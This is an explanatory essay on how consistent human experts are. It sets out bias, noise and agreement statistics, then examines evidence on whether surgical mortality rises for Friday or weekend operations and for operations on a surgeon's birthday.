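# How consistent are human experts? Evidence from surgery, tests, courts and clinics, and what it means for judging and checking AI

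## How expert error and inconsistency are measured

One trained person often decides whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, how long an offender should spend in prison, or whether an essay deserves a pass. Psychologists, physicians, lawyers and statisticians have studied how much such judgments vary when the case stays the same, and how much of the variation is error. The subject now matters to AI developers too, because they often score their systems against experts' answers and rely on experts to catch the systems' mistakes.

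*Postoperative Outcomes Following Preweekend Surgery* reports that, among 429,691 Ontario patients, those who had surgery just before a weekend fared somewhat worse than those who had it just after. Students also do worse on the same question when it comes near the end of a test. Both results can look like evidence that people judge worse when they are tired.

The test result comes fairly close to that. The question is the same wherever it appears in the test, and each student answers it alone. So if chance decided which students saw it late, the drop must come from the student's state or from running short of time. Professionals at work may not show the same drop.

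Death after surgery is a much less direct measure of expert judgment. *Association of day of the week with mortality after elective right hemicolectomy*, a study of bowel-cancer operations, gives two possible explanations for worse results late in the week. The first is that hospitals often have fewer resources at weekends, so help is slower to arrive during the unstable first days after a Friday operation. The second is that fatigue builds up over the week and makes the surgeon less accurate. According to the paper, firm causal evidence is lacking. Only the fatigue explanation concerns the surgeon. The patients may also differ. In *Hospital admission on weekends for patients who have surgery and 30-day mortality*, the odds of death were higher only among people with planned weekend admissions, who may have been ill enough to need preparation before their operation.

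People tend to confuse four different things, which can be illustrated with mammograms, the X-ray images doctors use to look for breast cancer. If a clinic's readers call cancer too often on average, they have a bias. If two readers reach different verdicts on the same image, they show between-expert disagreement. *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* gives the example of a physician who calls a mass cancerous and later, looking at the same image, calls it benign, which is within-expert inconsistency. The fourth is a change in patient outcomes. If more of the clinic's patients die in one year than in the next, the cause may have nothing to do with the readers.

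A clean measurement of expert inconsistency needs one identical case file, judged either once each by many experts or twice by the same expert. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates inconsistency with a less controlled example, in which two men are in a cardiology waiting room, both with chest pain during the workday. One goes home with a diagnosis of muscle strain, and the other is referred for an angiogram, an X-ray examination of the arteries. The paper attributes the difference to variation between doctors if two doctors saw the men, and to variation within one doctor if the same doctor saw both. But one man may be older or may have described his pain differently, which could also explain the different decisions.

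### Bias, noise and total error

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate bias and noise with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. A team is biased if its shots land close together but to one side of the bull's-eye, and noisy if they land all over the target. For judgments, **bias** is the average error in one direction, and **noise** is unwanted scatter among judgments of the same case.

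That definition counts only unwanted variability as noise. Nobody needs film reviewers to be identical, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, whereas an insurer or a court is supposed to judge the same case the same way. Noise also need not be random. Two judges produce it if each applies a fixed rule but their rules differ, a point that *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* takes from earlier work by Gilhooly and Sleeman.

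Bias and noise combine in a simple equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors, equals bias² + noise². Noise here means the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far judgments lie from their own average. *The risk of bias in denoising methods* (2022) has the same equation with the variance, which is the standard deviation squared, as its last term. The equation holds because each error is the bias plus the difference between that judgment and the average judgment. Squaring this sum gives bias², plus the squared difference, plus twice the product of the bias and the difference. The differences sum to zero, so the product term disappears when averaged over all the judgments, leaving bias² plus the average squared difference, which is noise².

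Suppose a large panel of valuers estimates the price of one house, in thousands of dollars, and the house then sells. The estimates are 5 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The mean squared error is 25 + 144 = 169, and its square root, 13, gives a typical error in the original units. Removing the bias completely would reduce the typical error only to 12. Keeping the bias but halving the noise would reduce the mean squared error to 25 + 36 = 61 and the typical error to just under 8. Kahneman told Nesterak that he suspects noise is the worse problem in many situations. The equation can't show whether he is right, because the balance between bias and noise differs from one field to the next. Squaring also treats errors in both directions alike, which suits house prices better than cancer diagnosis, where a missed tumour and a needless biopsy do different kinds of harm.

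Accuracy requires consistency because noise sets a lower limit on mean squared error. If the panel's noise stays at 12, its mean squared error cannot fall below 144, even if its average has no bias. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A physician who calls every mammogram normal is perfectly consistent but misses every cancer. The more consistent of two experts can also be the less accurate. A valuer with a bias of 5 and no noise has a mean squared error of 25, while a valuer with no bias and a noise of 4 has a mean squared error of 16.

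Random errors cancel out in an average, but a patient usually gets a single judgment. Dlugos and colleagues point to doctors' widely varying rates of referral for angiography. The overall rate may look right while some patients have examinations they do not need and others go without.

Kahneman and his co-authors divide noise further, and *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies their scheme to radiotherapy, where oncologists outline the tumour that the beam should hit. Level noise is a steady difference between experts, such as one oncologist always drawing larger outlines than another. Pattern noise appears when oncologists respond differently to particular kinds of tumour. Part of it is stable, and the rest, called occasion noise, comes from passing conditions such as fatigue or time pressure. The components are combined by adding their squares. In the house example, level noise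 of 8, stable pattern noise of 8 and occasion noise of 4 would give 64 + 64 + 16 = 144. Only the 16, from occasion noise, is inconsistency within an expert. A study in which each expert sees each case once cannot isolate it, because when two experts disagree, either might have judged the case differently a week earlier.

Researchers can measure noise, the scatter among judgments of the same case, without knowing the right answer, but they need more than one judgment to do it. In what Kahneman calls a noise audit, interchangeable professionals judge the same realistic cases and the auditor computes how much their judgments differ. Kahneman did this with insurance underwriters. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* reports a recent audit in which seven experts estimated the disease risks of releasing sihek, a kingfisher, into the wild. Between pairs of experts, best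 guesses differed by an average of 94% for one pathogen and 151% for another. Differences that large prove that some of the guesses were badly wrong, but they don't show which ones. In a second round, under a procedure that includes discussion, noise rose for nine of the twenty quantities and fell for seven.

### Measures of agreement

For judgments on a numerical scale, the usual summary is the **intraclass correlation** (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write it as the variance of interest, which here comes from real differences between the things rated, divided by the total variance. If real differences in quality among a set of essays contribute a variance of 75 to the marks and examiners' inconsistencies contribute 25, the ICC is 75/100, or 0.75. When the ICC is below 0.5, the unwanted variance is larger than the variance from real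 differences.

The same examiners can have different ICCs depending on the essays they mark. If the essays are nearly equal in quality, with a real variance of only 25, the ICC falls to 0.5 even though the examiners mark exactly as before. Two versions of the ICC also give different results when one examiner is consistently harsher. If she marks every essay ten points below her colleague and they otherwise match, the consistency ICC stays at 1 because it ignores a constant gap between examiners, while the absolute-agreement ICC falls. That gap could decide whether a student near the pass mark passes. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions in such cases.

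Researchers commonly measure agreement on yes-or-no verdicts with **Cohen's kappa**, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians each classify 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If each had assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

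Correcting for chance matters most when the finding is rare. If two readers each flag 5 mammograms out of 100 and never flag the same one, they still agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5, so their kappa is slightly below zero. A high percentage of agreement in screening can therefore be misleading. Kappa and the ICC also fail to detect shared errors, because two readers who miss the same cancers are counted as agreeing.

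### The size of an effect and its uncertainty

Studies of surgery usually report an **odds ratio**, the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another, where 1 means no difference. Odds are events divided by non-events, while risk is events divided by all cases. For a fair coin toss, the risk of heads is 50% and the odds of heads are 1 to 1.

When an event is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. *Who elects the weekend?* (Lapointe-Shaw and Bell, 2019) discusses a study of surgical patients in Ontario in which 2.6% of those admitted at a weekend died within 30 days, against 2.5% of those admitted on a weekday. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds ratio was 1.05. This result can be described as "five per cent higher odds of death" or as "about one more death per thousand patients". The second description is in terms of **absolute risk**,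 which a patient would want to know and which a ratio alone doesn't show. *What's the Risk* illustrates this with a risk that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% and one that doubles from 45% to 90%.

Odds ratios also mislead when events are common. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives the example of a trial in which 73.8% of people with fever took a malaria test when they had a subsidy for it, and 51% did so without one. People with the subsidy were 1.45 times as likely to take the test, but the odds ratio is 2.7. Reading that as "2.7 times as likely" badly overstates the effect. Readers can make the same mistake with studies of court rulings or test answers, where neither outcome is rare.

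Each of these figures comes from a limited sample, and a **confidence interval** shows the resulting uncertainty. In *Superstition in Surgery*, patients who had operations on Friday the 13th had an odds ratio of 1.02 for death, complications or readmission within 30 days, compared with patients on neighbouring Fridays, with a 95% interval of 0.94 to 1.09. The data are roughly compatible with anything from 6% lower odds to 9% higher odds, and much less compatible with a doubling. Small samples give wide intervals. The obstetricians' kappa of 0.69 is based on only 20 recordings, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 1.00.

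The 95% describes the method used to compute the interval, not the chance that the truth lies inside this particular interval, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. If researchers computed such intervals repeatedly, and all their assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An interval therefore does not account for sicker patients on one side of the comparison or for analysts who published only their most striking result.

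### From a difference to its cause

The surest way to learn whether a condition changes judgments is to assign it randomly, but no hospital will randomly assign patients to tired surgeons. Researchers instead look for a **natural experiment**, where chance or an administrative rule assigns conditions almost as a trial would. Friday the 13th is an example, because the calendar sets the date without regard to anyone's health. In *Superstition in Surgery*, the two groups of patients were balanced on the characteristics the researchers took into account. The comparison would be unreliable if nervous patients rescheduled their operations, so researchers need to check whether the groups differ. *Elective arthroplasty on “high-risk” calendar dates*, a study of hip and knee replacements, found that patients on Friday the 13th resembled those on other Fridays in age and other illnesses, though fewer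 of them took a common class of painkiller.

Comparing ordinary Fridays with other days is a much weaker experiment, because people choose which operations to schedule on Fridays and who performs them. Suppose surgeon A loses 1% of patients every day of the week, and surgeon B, who takes harder cases, loses 3%. A does 900 operations on Mondays and 100 on Fridays, and B does the reverse. There are then 12 deaths in 1,000 operations on Mondays and 28 in 1,000 on Fridays. Friday's death rate is more than twice Monday's, even though each surgeon's own rate is the same on both days.

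The remedy is to compare each surgeon only with his or her own record. Statisticians do this with **fixed effects**, which give every surgeon a separate baseline in the analysis. In the example, this makes the Friday effect disappear. Fudulu, Dimagli and colleagues (2022) adjusted for the responsible consultant and the hospital with a similar aim in *Weekday and outcomes of elective cardiac surgery in the UK*. Fixed effects remove only the influence of what is constant about a surgeon. The false signal remains if the same surgeon saves the frailest patients for Friday, or if the ward is short of nurses on Saturday.

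To judge any claim that experts perform worse under some condition, we therefore need to answer three questions. How large is the effect, in absolute terms as well as in ratios? Does it come from the expert, or from the patients, staffing and schedule? And have other researchers found it again in new data? People often get the last question wrong by simply counting "significant" and "non-significant" studies. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials that both find a difference of 3, one with a standard error (the typical sampling error of an estimate) of 2 and the other with a standard error of 1. By convention, only the more precise trial counts as significant, even though both found the same difference. Even when an effect is real and two studies each have an 80% chance of detecting it, there is a 32% chance that only one will. A failed replication is strong evidence against a finding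 only when its confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude an effect of the size first reported.

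## Deaths and complications by day of surgery

The best-known evidence that patients do worse after operations late in the week is *Day of week of procedure and 30 day mortality for elective surgery* (Aylin, Alexandrescu and colleagues, 2013). It covers 4,133,346 admissions for elective (planned) operations in English public hospitals between 2008 and 2011, after which 27,582 patients died within 30 days. The researchers linked hospital records to death certificates to include deaths at home. Counting only hospital deaths might have made Monday's patients look safer than they were, because more of them could go home before the weekend.

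Deaths rose with every working day:

| Day of operation | Deaths within 30 days, per 1,000 | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5.5 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 6.2 | 1.07 (1.03–1.12) |
| Wednesday | 6.7 | 1.15 (1.11–1.20) |
| Thursday | 7.0 | 1.21 (1.16–1.26) |
| Friday | 8.2 | 1.44 (1.39–1.50) |
| Weekend | 7.4 | 1.82 (1.71–1.94) |

Friday operations had 2.7 more deaths per thousand than Monday operations, or about one extra death for every 370 operations. The raw rates give an odds ratio of about 1.5, so the Friday result hardly depends on the statistical adjustment. The weekend result depends on it heavily, because the death rate was lower at weekends than on Fridays, but weekend patients had fewer other illnesses and lower-risk operations, so the model predicted fewer deaths among them. The researchers acknowledge that using Monday, the day with the lowest mortality,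 as the reference makes the rest of the week look worse. Compared with Wednesday, the odds of death on Friday were about 25% higher.

### Two studies from Ontario

In 2016, researchers in Ontario, Canada, looked for the same pattern in 402,899 elective operations and reported that it was absent. The odds ratio for death within 30 days was 1.08 for surgery on Friday compared with Monday (95% interval 0.97 to 1.21). Medical Xpress presented the result to the public as good news in *'Weekday effect' not a risk factor for death from elective surgery* (2016).

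*Postoperative Outcomes Following Preweekend Surgery*, a 2025 study by another group, used Ontario's health records to compare patients who had one of 25 common operations on the last working day before a weekend with patients who had one on the first working day after it. The odds ratio for death within 30 days was 1.09, with an interval of 1.03 to 1.16. HealthDay reported the study under the headline *Surgery Just Before The Weekend? Bad Idea, Study Says*.

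The results, 1.08 and 1.09, are practically the same. The headlines differ because the 2025 interval is only about half as wide and excludes 1, whereas the 2016 interval includes it. "No difference" was too strong a summary of the 2016 data, which were compatible with anything from 3% lower odds of death on Fridays to 21% higher. The figures for readmission to hospital are also close, at 1.02 in 2016 and 1.04 in 2025. Although there was very little disagreement to explain, the 2025 researchers treated the earlier finding as a conflict and suggested reasons for it, including real differences in method, such as the earlier study's restriction to elective operations with at least two days in hospital.

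The two studies also probably share many patients, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the patients were different. The first study covers 2002 to 2012 and the second 2007 to 2019, and both include hip and knee replacements, bowel resections and heart bypasses.

The Ontario results clearly disagree with the English one. The two Ontario intervals end at 1.21 and 1.16, while the English interval starts at 1.39. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large, so either the hospitals differ or the patients and records do.

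In absolute terms the Ontario effect is small. The main outcome in 2025 was a composite, which counts any patient who died, had a major complication or went back into hospital within 30 days. After adjustment, 8.49% of patients had such an event following surgery before the weekend, against 8.13% following surgery after it. If the day itself caused the difference, that is about one extra event per 280 operations, and the interval runs from roughly one in 480 to one in 200. Nearly all of these events are complications and readmissions. The adjusted death rates were 0.16% and 0.15%, a difference of roughly one death per 10,000 operations. (The model calculates these rates for a patient with a fixed set of characteristics, so they are not raw counts.)

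### Emergency operations and postponed cases

In the 2025 study, patients who had elective surgery before the weekend did slightly worse on the composite outcome (odds ratio 1.04, 1.02–1.07), while those who had emergency surgery then did slightly better (0.96, 0.94–0.99).

This probably doesn't mean that Friday is a good day for an emergency operation. Suppose two people each break a hip. One arrives on Thursday night and has surgery on Friday. The other arrives on Friday night and waits until Monday. The study counts the second person as an after-weekend patient, although the weekend delayed the treatment. If waiting does harm, it worsens Monday's figures and makes Friday look better by comparison.

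In *Is There a "Black Friday" for Geriatric Hip Fracture Surgery?*, older patients who came in on a Friday waited a median of 75 hours for their operation, compared with 47 hours for those who came in on other days. Their death rate was no higher, but only 83 patients came in on a Friday, far too few to detect a modest difference.

To test this explanation, the Ontario researchers removed patients who had emergency surgery two or more days after admission. The composite rate was then 8.24% before the weekend and 7.91% after it, and the researchers concluded that postponed cases accounted for the reversal. However, the relevant table in the supplement to *Postoperative Outcomes Following Preweekend Surgery* appears to combine elective and emergency patients, since its rates are only slightly below those of the whole cohort. Elective patients made up 85% of that cohort, so the combined rates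 are weak evidence about the remaining emergency patients. Postponement is a plausible explanation for the reversal, but the published figures don't establish it.

Urgency also affects the main result. The overall odds ratio for the composite outcome was 1.05, higher than both the elective (1.04) and emergency (0.96) figures. An overall figure normally lies between the figures for its parts, but it can fall outside them when the groups being compared contain different mixes of patients. Here, 17.2% of the operations before the weekend were urgent, against 13.8% of those after it. The adjustment factors listed with the results do not include urgency.

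A small difference in the share of urgent patients can noticeably change a group's death rate. If urgent patients died five times as often as elective ones and the day of surgery made no difference, the pre-weekend group would still have about 9% more deaths because it contains more urgent patients. This is the same excess that the study reported. The real gap between urgent and elective patients can be larger than fivefold. Among the weekday patients in *Hospital admission on weekends for patients who have surgery and 30-day mortality*, also from Ontario, about 2.9% of urgent patients died, against 0.2% of elective ones. Adjusting for age and other illnesses would remove some of this distortion, but probably not all of it. The elective figure of 1.04 is therefore a better guide than the overall 1.05, and the 1.09 for death needs more caution than its narrow interval suggests.

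The researchers also grouped patients by procedure in their model, to compare patients who had similar operations. But the method they describe, clustering with an independent correlation structure, changes the width of the confidence interval without changing the estimate, so differences in the mix of operations could still influence the result.

### Different patients

Friday's patients may be sicker in ways that hospital records do not capture. Friday and Monday patients look almost identical in the data that Aylin and colleagues used. No other illness was recorded for 72.3% of Friday patients and 72.8% of Monday patients, and 19.2% and 19.5%, respectively, had operations in the riskiest fifth. But these administrative records lack tumour stages and blood tests, and they don't show whether a "planned" operation had become urgent by the time it took place.

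A small number of high-risk patients whose extra risk was missing from the records could produce the English result. If one in twenty Friday patients had a 5.7% chance of dying and the rest had Monday's average risk, the Friday death rate would be about 8.1 per thousand, almost exactly the observed rate. Nobody has shown that such patients exist, but ruling them out would require records good enough to reveal a group this small.

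There are clearer signs of hidden differences at weekends. After elective bowel operations in England, 57 patients per thousand died when surgery was at a weekend, compared with 20 per thousand when it was on a Monday. *Association of day of the week with mortality after elective right hemicolectomy*, the Japanese study of bowel-cancer operations, reports that the English weekend rate is close to the Japanese death rate for the emergency version of the operation it studied. It suggests that the English figures may count some urgent cases as elective.

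The Ontario study of weekend admissions tests this more directly. Elective patients admitted at a weekend who had surgery that same weekend had 3.30 times the odds of death of comparable weekday patients. The odds ratio was 2.70 for those admitted at a weekend who had surgery on a later weekday. Since this second group also had higher odds of death, weekend surgery can't be the whole explanation. The illness that led to early admission is a likelier explanation. The odds ratios are imprecise, though, because deaths were rare, with 62 against 22 in the first comparison and 117 against 36 in the second.

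Weekend surgery can look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on which operations a hospital does at weekends. In *Comparing mortality in the elderly after proximal femur fractures and coxarthrosis*, which covers broken hips and planned surgery for worn hip joints, patients who had surgery at a weekend were more likely to die. The difference largely disappeared after adjustment, because weekend operations were mostly for acute cases. *Elective surgery during a global health crisis* reports the opposite pattern at a Portuguese hospital with a weekend programme of planned operations, where 2.1% of weekend patients had major complications, compared with 6.4% of weekday patients. The weekend operations were also shorter, with a median of 77 minutes compared with 128, so the hospital was probably reserving weekends for simpler work.

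The timing of deaths in the 2025 Ontario study also fits the idea that pre-weekend patients were sicker before surgery. Between 90 days and one year after surgery, about 1.06% of pre-weekend patients and 0.95% of post-weekend patients died, based on subtracting the adjusted death rate at 90 days from the rate at one year. A few days of poor care should do most of its harm early, so the relative gap of about 12% in these later deaths is easier to explain if the groups already differed, although a serious complication can also shorten a life by months or years.

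Aylin and colleagues also examined a set of low-risk operations that included hernia repairs, tonsil removals, varicose vein surgery and joint replacements. Among these patients, 2.4 per thousand died after Friday surgery, against 1.8 after Monday surgery, and the adjusted odds of death were 28% higher for Friday (5% to 56%). Hidden urgency is a less plausible explanation for this difference, because fewer of these patients are likely to have been urgent cases.

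### Different or tired surgeons

Hospitals may leave more of Friday's operations to less experienced surgeons. Separately, the same surgeon may operate worse on a Friday than on a Monday. Only the second possibility would bear on whether an individual expert is consistent.

Surgeons who operate on Fridays tend to be less experienced. In the 2016 Ontario data, 11.1% of surgeons operating on Fridays were in their first five years of practice, compared with 5.7% on Tuesdays. In the 2025 data, surgeons operating before the weekend had a median of 14 years in practice, compared with 17 for those operating after it.

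But experience doesn't seem to explain the extra deaths on Fridays. *Exploring the impact of consultants' experience on hospital mortality* (Ruiz, Bottle and Aylin, 2015) analysed 3,922,091 elective operations from the English records, under 21,196 consultants, the senior doctors in charge of the patients. Consultants on Fridays had a median of 7.9 years' experience, against 8.5 from Monday to Thursday. After adjustment for seniority, the odds ratio for death on Friday was 1.48, no lower than before. Patients of junior consultants had slightly lower odds of death (0.95), possibly because juniors receive easier cases. The 2016 Ontario study likewise found no relation between a surgeon's years of experience and patients' deaths. The 2015 paper used the same hospitals and years as the original English study, so it tests one explanation for the Friday effect but doesn't independently replicate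 the effect.

In the 2025 study's supplement, the odds ratio for the composite outcome was 1.11 after adjustment for patients and hospitals, and it dropped to 1.03 once the researchers added physician characteristics. (The main result with full adjustment is 1.05. A separate analysis with a wider window around the weekend also gave 1.03.) The researchers took the drop as a sign that the physicians matter a great deal, but it may reflect the operations more than the people performing them. The physician characteristics include the surgeon's specialty, which largely determines the type of operation. General surgeons, whose work includes removing inflamed appendixes, handled 34.0% of the cases before the weekend and 30.1% after it.

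If surgeons were tired by Friday, their operations should show it. The Japanese study is the most useful here because it recorded surgical details for 112,658 patients, and its figures don't suggest that surgeons were clumsier or slower on Fridays. The join between the two ends of the bowel later leaked in 1.6% of both Monday and Friday patients. Severe complications followed 4.8% of Monday operations and 4.6% of Friday ones. The median operation took 197 minutes on Mondays and 199 on Fridays, and blood loss was slightly lower on Fridays. These comparisons are unadjusted, and Monday's patients included more people over 75 and more advanced tumours, so easier cases on Fridays could hide a slight decline in the quality of surgery.

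Friday did not look worse after adjustment, although the researchers had predicted it would because they expected surgeons to put lower-risk patients on that day's list. The adjusted odds ratio for surgical death on Friday was 0.83 (0.68–1.03), compared with 1.49 (1.27–1.74) for elective bowel surgery in England. The higher risk of Friday bowel surgery in England is evidently not found everywhere.

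Fudulu and colleagues examined 371,500 elective heart operations in Britain. The raw death rate was 1.7% after Monday operations and 1.6% after Friday ones. The counts give an unadjusted odds ratio of about 0.94 for Friday, with an interval of roughly 0.86 to 1.03, well below the English figure of 1.44. After adjusting for the patient's condition, the hospital and the responsible consultant, the researchers found no statistically significant effect of the day on mortality (P = 0.081), and any tendency was towards fewer deaths at weekends. Aylin and colleagues had not found a clear Friday effect in English heart patients either, with an estimate of 1.15 (0.92–1.43) for coronary bypass operations.

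Even this analysis doesn't compare the same person operating on different days, because the consultant led the operation as first operator in only 79% of weekday cases.

None of this evidence can show that the same surgeon operates worse on a Friday. Researchers would need to compare each surgeon's results on different days, for similar patients who received similar care afterwards. They would also need to know how long the surgeon had been working, since someone who operates on Friday may have had Thursday off. None of these studies measured fatigue. The Japanese and British results make a large effect unlikely in the kinds of surgery they cover, but it is still unclear whether there is one in most other kinds.

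### Recovery over the weekend

The last explanation is that patients who have surgery on Friday spend their riskiest two days over the weekend, when the hospital has fewer staff. A nurse with too many patients may notice internal bleeding late, or the scan to confirm it may have to wait. Such delays could cause more deaths from treatable complications, which doctors call "failure to rescue", and so raise Friday's death rate even if the operations went as well as on other days.

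Some evidence fits this account. Aylin and colleagues cite a study of US veterans' hospitals in which patients who went to ordinary wards had 17% higher odds of death after Friday operations than after operations from Monday to Wednesday. They suggest the effect may be weaker after the biggest operations because intensive care units are more likely to offer a full service every day. That could also explain why heart surgery outcomes look the same all week. The 2025 Ontario researchers cite a large North American study in which patients who had surgery before a weekend were less likely to receive routine recovery steps on schedule, such as getting out of bed and having a urinary catheter removed. This finding shows a difference in care directly, without any assumption about who the patients were.

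But several of the account's predictions fail. Wednesday's patients in England had 15% higher odds of death than Monday's, although their first two days after surgery were Thursday and Friday. Some would still have been in hospital on Saturday, but so would many of Monday's patients (about half of them, in the 2016 Ontario study). If the first weekend were the main danger, Friday's higher odds of death should also be most pronounced soon after surgery. But Friday's odds ratio was similar for deaths within two days (1.42) and within 30 days (1.44). This second test is weaker evidence, because a complication missed on Saturday may not kill the patient until weeks later.

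In the 2025 Ontario study, limiting the analysis to patients who spent at least 48 hours in hospital after surgery excluded those who had gone home before the weekend could affect their care. If weekend care was to blame, the odds ratio should have risen clearly, but it went from 1.05 to 1.06. In the study of weekend admissions, urgent patients who had surgery at the weekend, with weekend staff, had almost the same odds of death as urgent weekday patients (odds ratio 1.02, 0.95–1.09).

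Emergency operations are especially informative because neither the patient nor the surgeon chooses the day. One example is surgery for a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. *Off-hour admission and mortality in acute type A aortic dissection* covers 25,608 patients who had this surgery in Germany. The odds of death in hospital were 20% higher for patients admitted on Saturday and 25% higher for those admitted on Sunday than for those admitted on Monday. No other day differed significantly from Monday, including Friday, even though Friday's patients were also recovering over a weekend. For this condition, any weekend problem therefore seems to lie more in diagnosis and surgery than in the care that follows.

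More weekend services might not remove the problem, either. *Seven-day services in surgery and the “weekend effect”* describes a Japanese teaching hospital that offers surgery all week. Elective patients did no worse at weekends, but emergency patients had 2.7 times the odds of death. That estimate is based on only 28 deaths, and its interval runs from 1.2 to 6.5, so the study is weak evidence.

### Other countries and newer studies

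*Weekend Surgical Care and Postoperative Mortality* (Smith, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017) pooled ten earlier studies with about 6.7 million elective patients. Compared with Mondays, the odds of death were 12% higher for elective operations on Thursdays and 24% higher on Fridays, according to the journal publisher's summary, *Evidence supports weekend effect for mortality after surgery* (Wolters Kluwer). If the English study is among the ten, as its size and date suggest, it supplies most of the patients. The 24% average may describe neither England, where the excess was far larger, nor Ontario, where it was far smaller. Smith and colleagues could draw no conclusion about the cause.

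Results also vary between other countries, with one international comparison finding a Friday excess of up to 20% in the Netherlands and little effect in Australia. This variation counts against fatigue as the only explanation, since surgeons have no obvious reason to tire by Friday in England but not in Japan. Differences in how hospitals organise their weekends fit the results better. Differences in which operations each country records as elective would also fit, and the existing studies cannot separate the two explanations.

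The Japanese researchers discuss another theory, that the effect appears where a few large centres do most of the surgery, as in Britain and the United States, and fades where the surgery is spread across many hospitals, as in Canada and Japan. They also note that a study of ten busy British heart centres found no weekend effect, which is a problem for this theory.

Recent studies have mostly found little or no difference between days, although several examine weekends rather than Fridays. *No Weekend Effect in Elective Primary Total Knee Arthroplasty* covers 437,121 knee replacements in the United States, but only a small group were weekend patients and very few patients died on any day. *Weekend Hospital Admission and Outcomes Following Emergency Cholecystectomy* covers 194,787 emergency gallbladder removals between 2018 and 2022. Patients admitted at weekends were no more likely to die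 in hospital than those admitted on weekdays.

In a newer study, *Pre-weekend effect in pulmonary resection for non-small cell lung cancer*, Hamaji, Miyamoto and colleagues (2026) compared lung-cancer operations on Fridays or before holidays with those on other days, and found no sign of more complications or shorter survival. The hazard ratio for death, which compares death rates over the whole follow-up period, was 0.91, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.29, so the study could have missed an excess as small as Ontario's. In England, lung operations had shown one of the largest Friday effects, with an odds ratio of 1.75 for death within 30 days.

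## Operations on a surgeon's birthday or after a night at work

If patients die more often after operations on their surgeon's birthday, the surgeon is a more plausible cause than in the weekday studies. The wards have their usual staff that day, and patients are unlikely to know the date, so they can't choose or avoid it. Birthdays also fall on every day of the week and in every season. Researchers can make a similar comparison between a surgeon's operations after a night working on call and the same surgeon's operations after a night off.

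### The birthday study

*Patient mortality after surgery on the surgeon’s birthday* (Kato, Jena and Tsugawa, 2020) used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that covers older people, to analyse 980,876 emergency operations by 47,489 surgeons between 2011 and 2014. The patients were aged 65 to 99, and the 17 types of operation included hip-fracture repairs, heart bypasses and bowel resections. The researchers studied only emergencies operated on within three days of admission, because surgeons and patients have less freedom to choose each other in such cases.

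Of the 2,064 patients who had surgery on their surgeon's birthday, 145 (7.0%) died within 30 days, compared with 5.6% of those who had surgery on other days. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the gap was 1.6 percentage points. It narrowed to 1.3 points (6.9% against 5.6%) when the researchers used fixed effects to compare patients of the same surgeon. That estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 2.5 points and a P value of 0.03. If birthdays made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time.

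The study is very large, but its precision depends almost entirely on the 2,064 birthday patients. For them, a difference of 1.3 percentage points means about 27 extra deaths, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 52. If two or three of the 145 birthday patients who died had lived, the interval would have reached zero.

Significant results from small samples also tend to overstate the true effect. With this many birthday patients, only a gap of about 1.2 points or more would count as significant. If the true effect were 0.3 points, which would still be serious, a study of this size would find a significant increase only about one time in 14, and its estimate would then be at least four times the true effect. So the estimate of 1.3 points is probably too high, even if birthdays do matter.

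The size of the effect is also hard to believe on medical grounds. Kato and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of deaths after surgery are preventable. At a death rate of 5.6%, that means 1.1 to 2.2 preventable deaths per hundred patients. Another 1.3 would increase preventable deaths by about 60% to 120%, which seems too much for distractions like phone messages and dinner plans to cause. The researchers compare their 23% relative increase in deaths with a 27% increase among emergency patients admitted on public holidays in Scotland. But holidays also change hospital staffing and the mix of patients, as they acknowledge, so a birthday ought to have a much smaller effect.

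### Checks and objections

Kato and colleagues also ran an event study, which tracks an outcome over the days before and after a date. They grouped operations into two-day periods, from two weeks before the birthday to two weeks after it, and found higher mortality in the period containing the birthday. A gradual change in the surgeon's patients is therefore an unlikely explanation. But that period includes the day after the birthday, so the analysis can't show that mortality rose only on the birthday. The event study also relies on the same 145 deaths, so it adds no independent evidence.

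To see how easily chance could produce the result, the researchers gave the surgeons random false birthdays 1,000 times. The increase on the real birthdays was larger than 99.5% of those on the false ones, which is somewhat stronger evidence than the P value. The researchers also found no increase six months from the surgeons' birthdays, and concluded that chance could not explain the finding. That conclusion is too strong, because a fluke on one date doesn't make a fluke on another more likely.

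Dinerstein (2020), in *Are Surgeons More Likely To Kill You On Their Birthday?*, accused the researchers of data dredging, or searching through data until something striking turns up. Testing false birthdays can't rule that out, because it checks only the comparison that the researchers published. But Dinerstein, a vascular surgeon, relies most on the weak argument that no single type of operation showed a significant difference. If the 2,064 patients were spread evenly over 17 types, each type would have about 121 patients and 7 expected deaths, and the birthday effect would add one or two, too few for any analysis to detect. Estimated mortality was higher on birthdays for all but two of the types that the researchers could examine.

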